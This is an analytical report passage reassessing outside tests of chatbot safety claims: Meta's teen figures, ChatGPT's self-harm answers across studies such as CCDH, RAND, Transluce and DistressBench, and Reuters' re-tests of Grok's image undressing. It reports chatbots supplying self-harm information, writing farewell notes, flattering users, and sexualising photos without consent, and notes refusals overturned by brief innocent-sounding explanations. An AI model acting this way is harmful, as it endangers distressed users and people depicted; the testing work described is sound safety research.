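Outsiders cannot recalculate this figure, just as they could not recalculate Google's claim about policy violations in its AI Overviews. Gülen did not report how sexual content was defined or detected, or which 30 days were covered, and each of these could change the result. Software that misses half of all sexual responses would halve the figure, and a definition that excludes romantic scenes without explicit language might do the same. If the 30 days came after Meta had begun changing its products, the figure applies to a partly repaired chatbot and cannot be used to rebut tests that began in January.

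The 0.02% figure may also miss many of the relevant children. It covers users under 18, but some teenagers give an adult birthday. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), by two Meta executives, explains that the company uses AI to identify suspected teenagers who claim to be adults. It is unclear whether the figure includes the users Meta identified this way, and it can't include those Meta failed to identify.

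On 27 May 2025, attorneys general from 28 states sent Meta a letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), that took nearly all its facts about the chatbots from the newspaper's tests. They asked six questions, with answers due by 10 June, about whether Meta had removed safeguards, whether sexual role-play was still available to minors or involved characters posing as minors, and whether the company would stop it. A staged test is a good reason to ask these questions because they concern what the product can do. But the officials didn't ask how Meta had counted its 0.02%, although their authority to press for details put them in a much better position than a journalist to get an answer.

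A settlement over Meta's social media products offers a possible model for checking such figures. In August 2026, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general, still awaiting court approval. Under it, an independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years, and the company will regularly measure how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources". With that access, an auditor could sample teenagers' chatbot conversations, apply a published definition and count again. However, Meta's summary of the terms does not mention chatbots, so nothing in it clearly requires such a check.

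### Meta's rules for teenagers in late 2026

Meta has tightened its rules several times since the newspaper's tests. In August 2025 it said it was training its AI not to engage with teenagers on certain sensitive topics and was limiting them to a select group of characters "for now", as MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reported. In January 2026, Meta announced in an update to Mosseri and Wang's post that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The suspension covers users who have given a teenage birthday and those whom Meta's age-prediction technology flags as likely teenagers.

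According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teenagers can talk to Meta AI but not to AI characters. Meta AI should not engage with them on suicide or eating disorders, or in romantic or sexual conversations, and should point them to help where appropriate. Parents who supervise an account can see up to ten topics from the past week, but not the messages or replies. The topics are very broad. "Relationships" covers friendships, families and couples, so a parent who saw it could not tell whether Meta AI had engaged in a romantic or sexual conversation.

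Meta has since added more oversight. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that in October Meta brought parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can likewise see topics but not conversations.

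In August 2026 a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, went further than Meta's own promises by ordering the company to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. PBS reported that the order sets no deadline and that Meta plans to appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that he had hoped for a similar ban in the nationwide agreement (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

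The tests by the Journal and 404 Media came too early to show whether the current rules work, as did a broader assessment by Common Sense Media in August 2025. Common Sense Media's founder accused Meta AI of a "complete failure to protect teens". That was an overstatement, because in the assessment the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources, though unreliably.

A useful re-test now would start with accounts registered to teenagers, on Instagram and in the Meta AI app, and count turns and refusals. Testers would have to pose as minors, which carries legal risks. The re-test would also repeat the scripts from accounts with adult birthdays whose users mention being 14, since the 2025 fix probably fell short there. Meta's age prediction should now catch some of those accounts, but it may need time and ordinary activity, which a new test account would lack.

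## Asking ChatGPT the same self-harm questions after an upgrade

The people who tested OpenAI's ChatGPT on suicide and self-harm in 2025 gave readers more information than the Wall Street Journal had. Some published counts, and some repeated their questions after OpenAI promised improvements or released a new model. Their results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. In October 2025 a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), reported that GPT-5 had given more harmful answers than the model it replaced. Later that month OpenAI reported a large fall in bad answers. Both reports could be right, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5 in between.

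### The question about tall structures

In June 2025, Stanford researchers and their colleagues described a prompt in which a user mentions a personal loss and then asks for facts about tall structures in a city. Futurism reported that GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, missed the connection and supplied a detailed list.

I think it is fair to call the bare list a failure, though one can dispute this. Any guidebook contains the same facts, and most people who ask about a landmark after bad news are in no danger. But this user put the two sentences side by side, and a counsellor would want to know why before answering. A chatbot can ask too, and the question would barely inconvenience a tourist.

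Nearly two months later, Futurism asked ChatGPT the same question again and still got the information. The day before, OpenAI had admitted that ChatGPT had missed signs of delusion in users, and had promised better safeguards. The article doesn't state how many times the reporter tried, and it quotes no reply from OpenAI. One try is enough to show that the failure was still possible, but not that a repair had failed, because OpenAI had promised a change and had not said it was finished.

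Futurism also described an experiment at Northeastern University that shows how easily two honest testers could disagree. The free version of GPT-4o declined the researchers' questions about self-harm, while the paid version gave advice that could have helped someone hurt themselves. The paid version also responded well when the user openly stated their intent, but gave dangerous details once the user framed the request differently in the same chat.

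In late October 2025, OpenAI announced that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer answers about suicide and self-harm that broke company policy. The Guardian tested the updated model with reworded prompts that again combined signs of distress with a practical question. Some replies offered crisis resources and then supplied the requested information anyway. OpenAI did not tell the newspaper whether those replies broke its policy, but said that detecting signs of self-harm in a conversation remained an area of research.

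The Guardian's results are compatible with OpenAI's claimed 65% reduction. Suppose the old model failed on 20% of difficult prompts and the new one fails on 7%, which is a 65% reduction. Someone who tries ten such prompts would have seen at least one failure 89% of the time before the update, and would still see one 52% of the time after it. To test the claim, the newspaper would have needed to run the same rewordings many times on both versions. It did show that OpenAI's fix left gaps that a reporter could find in a short session. OpenAI's figure also depends on its own definition of a bad answer.

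### RAND's 30 questions and Live Science's handful

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, repeated their questions to account for chance variation in chatbot replies. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one. The team then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies. Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025) discusses the study in the context of rising need and too few professionals to meet it.

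RAND's scorers recorded whether each reply answered the question directly. This measure indicates harm only when read together with the clinicians' risk rating, since a direct answer to a request for national statistics is proper. The chatbots gave no direct answers to the questions in the highest risk group, but they were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. In *ChatGPT answered high-risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, McBain told 404 Media that ChatGPT was the only one of the three that would readily explain one method.

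The rule also doesn't account for the quality of a refusal. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that refusals usually came with a generic suggestion to talk to a friend, a professional or a hotline. ChatGPT consistently gave an older hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. The hotline number might matter much more to a person in trouble than whether the reply met RAND's definition of "direct".

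Live Science then asked similar questions itself. ChatGPT and Gemini answered some of them, including at least one of the very risky kind that had never received a direct answer in RAND's tests. The reporters also tried GPT-5, which seemed more cautious but still gave direct answers. OpenAI pointed to a blog post in which it acknowledged that its safeguards had not always worked as intended in sensitive conversations and reported that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Google said it trained its models to recognise signs of suicide risk.

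The two sets of results are compatible. A question that produces no failures in 100 tries could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the result is weak evidence about a differently worded question. Live Science also held conversations, in which earlier answers could influence later ones. It made too few attempts to estimate a rate for GPT-5, so its results neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's 25% figure.

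### What CCDH's 53% measures

For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT on a larger scale than the newsrooms had, using three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third was curious about alcohol and drugs. Each persona had a list of 20 prompts and a free ChatGPT account registered to a 13-year-old in the United States. The researchers recorded their screens during conversations of up to two hours and followed up on some of the chatbot's suggestions. When ChatGPT refused, a short, innocent-sounding explanation was enough to change its answer.

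The researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. ChatGPT gave the depressed persona its first harmful answer within 2 minutes of registration and wrote farewell notes for her after 72 minutes. These times are hard to interpret because they depend partly on when the researcher reached each prompt, and a request near the end of a two-hour script can't produce an early failure.

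The headline rate of 53% came from a separate exercise. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to OpenAI's developer interface 20 times, read all 1,200 responses themselves, and judged 638 harmful. A response could count as harmful even if it included a warning.

In PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express thoughts of self-harm to contact mental health professionals or people they trust. PBS also reported that the chatbot frequently shared useful information, such as a crisis hotline. Neither point contradicts CCDH's count, since one reply can contain both a hotline and something dangerous.

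The 53% comes from requests sent through the developer interface, which carry no registered birthday, so it isn't the rate for 13-year-old account holders. The recorded conversations did use accounts with a registered age of 13, but CCDH reported them as case studies without a comparable rate.

The number 1,200 also makes the result look more precise than it is, because 20 answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same result. With 20 answers per prompt, the effective number of independent responses is

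1,200 / (1 + 19ρ)

If ρ is 0, the margin of error around 53% is about 3 percentage points. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,200 responses are equivalent to about 114 independent ones, and the margin is about 9 points. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 60, and the margin is nearly 13 points. These margins also assume that the prompts were a random sample of dangerous questions, but the researchers chose them. The foreword to the report calls the harmful outputs "statistically significant", but the report doesn't compare the 53% with anything, so it's unclear what the phrase means. The 638 failures do strongly support the claim, made in the same sentence, that other people could reproduce the outputs.

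### Did GPT-5 get worse?

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, CCDH retested ChatGPT. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports that the group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's responses harmful (43%) and 63 of GPT-5's (53%). Quinn calls this "a notable increase in risk".

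Because both models received the same prompts, the natural analysis compares them prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both models failed, or neither did, cannot show which is worse. Let b be the number of prompts that drew a harmful answer only from GPT-5, and c the number that drew one only from GPT-4o. If the models are equally dangerous, each of these b + c prompts was as likely to go one way as the other, so b and c should be close. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures the imbalance as

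(b − c)² / (b + c)

If a is the number of prompts on which both models failed, the published totals give a + b = 63 and a + c = 52, so b − c = 11 and the numerator is 121. The totals don't determine a, so the denominator could be anywhere from 11 to 115. The p-value in the table is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the two models were equally likely to fail.

| Harmful only on GPT-4o (c) | Harmful only on GPT-5 (b) | Test statistic | p-value |
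|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11.0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 16 | 5.8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 21 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 26 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 36 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| 52 | 63 | 1.1 | 0.31 |

If GPT-5 failed every prompt that GPT-4o had failed and 11 more, the evidence that it was worse is strong. If GPT-5 fixed 15 old failures and introduced 26 new ones, the net increase is still 11, but it is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. An exact version of the test, better suited to small counts, is stricter. With a net increase of 11, it gives a significant result only if GPT-5 fixed 7 or fewer old failures.

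The true value of c is probably below 25, which is about what we would expect if failures on the two models were independent, because a prompt that one model fails on is usually more likely to make its successor fail too. Plausible values of c still fall on both sides of the threshold. Quinn mentions that GPT-5 answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, which we already knew because b is at least 11. The 120 pairs of labels would give the exact values of b and c, but they wouldn't remove the randomness in asking each model only once. Running each prompt 20 times, as in the first study, would have been a better design.

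I think GPT-5 was probably no safer than GPT-4o on these prompts and may have been worse. This is a weaker claim than CCDH's, but it is still awkward for OpenAI, which had presented the new model as an improvement. GPT-5 used what OpenAI called "safe completion", in which the model gives the most helpful answer it can within safety limits. CCDH found warnings next to risky content, which is one way that approach can fail.

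The finding about follow-ups has much stronger statistical support. According to Quinn, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue 99% of the time and GPT-4o 9%. If both are shares of the 120 responses, the test statistic is at least 106 regardless of how the prompts overlap, so chance can't explain the difference. The finding's meaning is less clear, because offering to do more at the end of nearly every reply is a stylistic habit. It is dangerous when the offer extends a harmful answer, but may be useful when it leads towards help.

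GPT-4o's own results are also a reason for caution when comparing CCDH's reports. In the first study, 47% of its harmful responses included a follow-up suggestion. At that rate, harmful responses alone would have put follow-ups in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers in the second study, but the reported figure was 9%. Its harmful-response rate was also 53% on the first set of prompts and 43% on the second, a gap as wide as the one between the two models. Different prompts, definitions or settings could explain these discrepancies, as could changes to GPT-4o.

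OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect changes it had made in early October. These included an update to GPT-5 meant to detect distress more accurately, automatic switching of sensitive conversations to safer models, and parental controls. It also objected that CCDH had used the developer interface rather than the consumer app, which has additional safeguards.

The point about timing is fair, since CCDH's numbers can't be applied to the updated model. But people had by then been using the original GPT-5 for about two months, and OpenAI didn't dispute what that version had done. The objection about the interface is harder to judge. A Canadian audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT's app tested safer than its developer interface, which supports OpenAI's objection, but a much larger 2026 study mostly suggests the opposite.

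### Larger tests in 2026

That study came from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave. It avoided many of the weaknesses of the 2025 re-tests by giving old and new models the same 157 simulated users, each played by software and showing signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Transluce tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, producing more than 50,000 conversations that averaged about 20 messages. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

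Newer models did far better when a user was obviously in crisis. Transluce found that they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support much more often. The newer models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This gap leaves little doubt that the leading models have improved since the 2025 tests.

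Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell messages. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response, so that a model urges the user to seek support and then supplies the material anyway. The Guardian had found the same mixture in 2025. This is an improvement on older models, which more often gave the harmful part alone, but a test that only checks whether a response includes a hotline would miss the harmful part.

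OpenAI told Axios that the report showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work to do. Google said Gemini continued to improve, and Anthropic said that such reports showed where its safeguards held up and where they could improve. All three had cooperated with the study, and OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. That gives the companies some influence over the evidence. However, outsiders can check much of it because Transluce published its transcripts, judgements and a template of the agreements it had signed.

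The cooperation also let Transluce compare consumer apps with developer interfaces. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that display crisis resources. This weakens OpenAI's objection to CCDH but does not refute it. The oldest models were no longer in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the developer interface, and nobody can now establish how GPT-4o or the original GPT-5 would have compared in the app in 2025. The Canadian audit may also have found a difference because it used adversarial prompts, which separate filters are designed to catch.

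Mpathic, a Seattle company, relied more heavily on clinicians for its mPACT benchmark, with 50 of them designing 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of six models on safety and helpfulness combined, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses. All six did worse on a separate test about eating disorders, where users presented risky behaviour as discipline or fitness. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team behind the Tessa chatbot, endorsed the benchmark in a press release carried by WBOC.

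The mPACT results fit Transluce's reasonably well, since in both, models handled explicit signs of danger better than indirect ones. But AI laboratories pay Mpathic to improve their models, and the two models it singled out for praise date from 2025. I put more weight on the general pattern than on the ranking.

### What it means to miss a resource

In October 2026, TIME published *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which reported on research showing that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The description matches *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the data company Scale AI released that month, though the benchmark's details are less alarming than TIME's headline.

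Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them three turns long. For each conversation, they also agreed on what a good reply should do and gave each item a weight. A model's score is the weight of the items it meets as a share of the total. If the only two items are recognising the danger, with a weight of 15, and naming the right service, with a weight of 5, a reply that does only the first scores 75%. The team ran 25 models three times each. Three AI judges scored the replies, and they agreed with clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

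The median model earned 71.4% of the weight and the best earned 88.4%. Models rarely produced harmful content or moralised, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for de-escalation (calming a crisis). This standard is very different from the ones RAND and CCDH used in 2025, under which a model could do well by refusing. One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that checks only for harmful answers would have passed those replies.

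The headline finding comes from 36,337 conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), it then missed at least one resource step that the clinicians had specified. Usually the model still gave some help, but it was incomplete or too general for the situation. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, they found that the model had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% and offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5%. Extrapolated to all 12,824, that 5.5% is about 2% of the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis.

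Two percent is still a lot of people if it holds for real users, but DistressBench can't establish whether it does. The team tested models outside their consumer apps, so its results don't include the resource banners that Transluce found there. A banner might reach some of the people the model didn't direct to any help, but it would do less for someone who needed a specific safety step, such as a plan for getting through the night.

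There are also reasons to be cautious about the rankings. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and a simple adjustment for length moves the top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, from first place to seventh. Meta has also owned 49% of Scale AI since 2025. Muse Spark 1.3, the newer version, scored 84.9%, down from 88.4% for Muse Spark 1.2, so a newer version does not necessarily give better answers in a crisis.

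Rein and colleagues also tested why models leave things out. They showed each of 22 models its own reply alongside one that met a criterion the model had failed, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85% of the failed criteria, by weight, the model could identify the better-scoring reply when told the criterion but did not prefer it otherwise. Most omissions therefore don't seem to come from inability. OpenAI's next upgrade could presumably make ChatGPT do more of what these clinicians wanted, if the company agreed with them about what a good reply contains.

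OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. Outsiders can use it to check the company's claims, which they could not do with the 65% figure. The benchmark would be more convincing alongside tests that OpenAI did not design.

Very long conversations remain the least understood. In a separate part of DistressBench, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. The most common was flattering agreement with the user, followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing psychosis. The testers were trying to make the model fail, so this rate doesn't show how often it would fail in ordinary use. But the same model does well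 on conventional tests, in which a tester asks one question and checks for a refusal. Reporters ran most of their 2025 re-tests this way.

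## Grok's image editing: a re-test after announced restrictions

Users had been getting Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in ordinary photographs. In January 2026, just after the social network X, which Musk also controls, announced restrictions, Reuters tested Grok in two rounds about two weeks apart. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The drop, from 82% to 67%, is small enough to be due to chance.

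### The wave of edited photos and X's response

In late December 2025, X added a button for editing pictures on the network with Grok. People could also ask Grok's public account, @Grok, to edit a photo, and it would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women, and some targeted children. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

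The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had tested ChatGPT the year before, put the total at about 3 million, using a broader definition that included men and children. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone could move that figure by about a fifth in either direction, to roughly 18,000 or 28,000.

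On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that the British prime minister's spokesperson said the change merely made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service". Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so the day after. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X.

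X announced wider restrictions on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images through the account and through "Grok in X", but only in countries where they were illegal.

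Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" the next day, while Reuters' first round was under way, but kept its investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would "carefully assess" the changes. On 26 January it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

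### How Reuters ran its two rounds

Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed. The Independent reported the details in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

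The reporters tested this harmful feature carefully, using photos of themselves so that they didn't need to humiliate a stranger. They also never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could fall under American law against abusive images, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced anything more explicit. It does show whether Grok met the standard X had just set, which covered bikinis and similar clothing.

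In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. Reuters did not publish how many prompts included each warning, but only ten prompts failed, so at most 41 can have included the warning about vulnerability. Grok therefore complied with at least 31 of 41 such prompts, or 76%. By the same reasoning, it complied with at least 63% of the prompts in which the reporters said the images would be used to degrade someone.

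Reuters asked X and xAI for comment, waited five days and ran a second round of 43 prompts on 27 and 28 January. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 29 of them. The companies did not answer detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", which Nolan had also received on 9 January.

The 24 prompts that did not produce a sexualised image of the subject are hard to interpret. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. Sometimes it did not respond, gave a generic error or returned pictures of a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. An error might have come from a safeguard or an overloaded server. The pictures of someone else may well have been deliberate, because the content-detection company Copyleaks had noticed Grok giving generic or toned-down versions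 of requests on X in mid-January, according to CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*. Reuters could not always establish why a prompt failed, so the share of failed prompts may overstate how often Grok recognised a harmful request.

### Did Grok improve between the rounds?

The harmful-response rate fell from 82% to 67%. Each rate is uncertain because each round was small.

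| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Prompts that produced sexualised images | 45 | 29 |
| Harmful-response rate | 82% | 67% |
| 95% interval for the rate | 70% to 90% | 53% to 80% |

Comparing two rates requires an interval for the difference between them. If the rounds had rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

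The standard error for Reuters' figures is 8.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed fall of 14 points, from roughly −3 to +32. A negative value would mean that Grok had become slightly worse. If Grok's true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.10).

Reuters wrote that it could not determine whether the lower rate reflected changes to the model, changes to policy or randomness. Randomness alone could explain the fall, but the interval also includes a fall of 30 points, so reporting that nothing had changed would be as wrong as reporting an improvement. A one-sided test for improvement would halve the p-value to 0.05, right at the usual threshold, but it would be legitimate only if chosen before seeing the rate fall.

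A fall from 82% to 67% is hard to detect with so few prompts. Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. About 30 per round would have been enough to detect a fall to 50%, and fewer would have been enough to detect the near-total stop most people would expect from a fix. The test could therefore rule out a thorough fix, but it was too small to measure a partial one.

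The formula also understates the uncertainty because it treats the prompts as independent. At least one reporter used the same colleague's photo in several requests, making the scenario crueller each time, and Grok kept complying. If such follow-ups halved the effective number of prompts, the interval would run from about −10 to +39 points. The mix of requests may also have changed between rounds. The Independent describes a "second batch" without specifying whether it repeated the first, so harder or milder prompts could account for some of the fall. Using the same prompts in both rounds, each in a new conversation, would have removed both problems.

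xAI later told a Dutch court that it had strengthened its safeguards on 20 January, between the two rounds, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Reuters had asked for this information and not received it. The change makes a real improvement more likely than it would seem from the p-value alone. It also reflects badly on xAI, because Grok still complied with two-thirds of the prompts a week after the company had tightened its safeguards for at least the second time that month.

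### What the rival chatbots add

Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images, usually with a warning about consent. Meta told Reuters that it firmly opposed such images and that its tools would not comply with requests for them. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its products. Alphabet did not reply.

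The Independent does not give the number of prompts each rival received, but the number makes little difference. If a rival complied as often as Grok did in its better round, it would comply with none of five prompts only about 0.4% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between Grok and the others, though it may explain the difference between Grok's two rounds.

Three other systems refused the same requests, which answers a possible complaint that the requests were ambiguous and shows that refusing them was technically feasible in January 2026. The reporters did not disguise their prompts, and they often stated outright that the subject had not agreed. xAI could fairly argue that no filter catches every disguised request, but that argument would not apply to these prompts.

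The rivals refused every request, so their results can't help show whether Grok improved. If ChatGPT had complied less often in the second round than in the first, the new prompts would probably have been harder. The refusals also don't show that the rivals are safe against a more determined user, because Reuters made plain requests.

Reuters could have learned more about Grok by adding prompts that said the subject had consented. If Grok complied equally often with and without consent, the warnings had no effect on its compliance. X's rule for the public account applied regardless of consent, so a system following it would have refused both kinds of prompt.

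### Why the app and website stayed open

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three main ways to use Grok. The @Grok account replies in public threads on X. "Grok on X" is a chat within X, and its results are private unless the user shares a link. xAI's standalone app and website also keep results private unless the user shares them. From July 2025, all three used the same image model, Grok Imagine.

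Products that share a model can have different safeguards. If a company trains the model itself to refuse a request, the refusal should apply wherever people use the model. A company in a hurry is more likely to filter requests before they reach the model, check the finished images, or limit which accounts can use the feature. Those safeguards apply only in the products where the company has installed them. X's announcement of 14 January covered the @Grok account and, in some countries, Grok on X. It included no equivalent promise about the standalone app or website.

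When X launched its editing button in December, pressing it sent the user to Grok's website, which made the edit, and the user could then post the picture back on X. A filter on the @Grok account would not block images made this way. On 16 January the Guardian reported that it had used Grok to make short videos of real women stripping to bikinis from publicly available photographs, and had posted them on X without any apparent moderation. To protect the people in the photos, X would have needed to check uploads as well as requests to the @Grok account.

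Test results differed between Grok's public account and its app and website, but they don't contradict each other. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the public account was largely ignoring requests for bikinis, although it still put women in some other close-fitting outfits. They also found that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

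AI Forensics reached a similar conclusion from 2,000 user conversations with Grok that it analysed on 19 January. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, and that users could avoid X's restrictions by using the website or the Grok Imagine tool. Outsiders can see private results only when users share them, so this sample may not be typical. Much of the sexual content may also have depicted invented adults rather than real people who had been undressed. The finding about the website is the important one, though it dates from a day before xAI says it strengthened the safeguards there.

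Desmarais tried a prompt on 20 January. Grok produced no image and replied that xAI had blocked such requests. This one result is weak evidence of a fix, because Grok also did not comply with between a fifth and a third of Reuters' prompts. The reply adds little, since a chatbot can confidently describe its safeguards whether or not they work.

The steep fall in AI Forensics' first set of figures may partly reflect fewer requests. The share of public images that are sexualised depends on how often people ask for them as well as how often Grok complies, and the same is true of the share of sexual responses that Meta published for its chatbots. Some users probably stopped asking in public once X had restricted the feature to subscribers and regulators were watching. Reuters' prompts come closer to measuring compliance alone, but The Independent does not specify which Grok product the reporters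 used. If they used the app, their results show that X's promise left out a product that could do the same thing, not that X broke its promise about the public account.

British law had a similar gap. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share material with one another, so a private exchange between one person and a chatbot can fall outside it. Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI the same day. Creating or requesting an intimate image without consent became unlawful in Britain only on 6 February, after both of Reuters' rounds of testing. X's promise to block images where they were illegal may therefore not have applied to the British reporters either.

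### The Dutch court and one video

An outside test had its clearest legal effect in Amsterdam. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, demanded on 4 February that xAI and X disable the undressing feature, and later took them to court. On 9 March, according to the court's judgment, lawyers for the companies wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without consent. That same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person, and Grok produced a sexualised video without checking whether the person had agreed.

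The court ruled against the companies on 26 March. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the video "raises reasonable doubt" about how certain the companies could be that their measures were adequate. Offlimits had also filed the Guardian's January test, and the judgment cited CCDH's estimate of the number of images.

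One video was enough to refute the companies' claim that Grok did not permit the images at all. If they had claimed that their safeguards blocked 95% of such requests, a single success would have been compatible with that, and Offlimits would have needed a count like Reuters'. The companies' case was also inconsistent, because they argued both that Grok could no longer generate child sexual abuse material and that nobody could guarantee this completely. They admitted that they had not tested prompts that mentioned ages under 18, because doing so would be illegal.

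The judge prohibited xAI from producing sexualised images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its network while the violations continue. Each of the three companies in the case must pay €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. According to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*, the judge accepted that X had done some work to stop the images but thought it unclear whether the changes were working. These were summary proceedings, so the order was immediately enforceable but did not finally settle whether the companies were liable.

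### Other decisions up to December 2026

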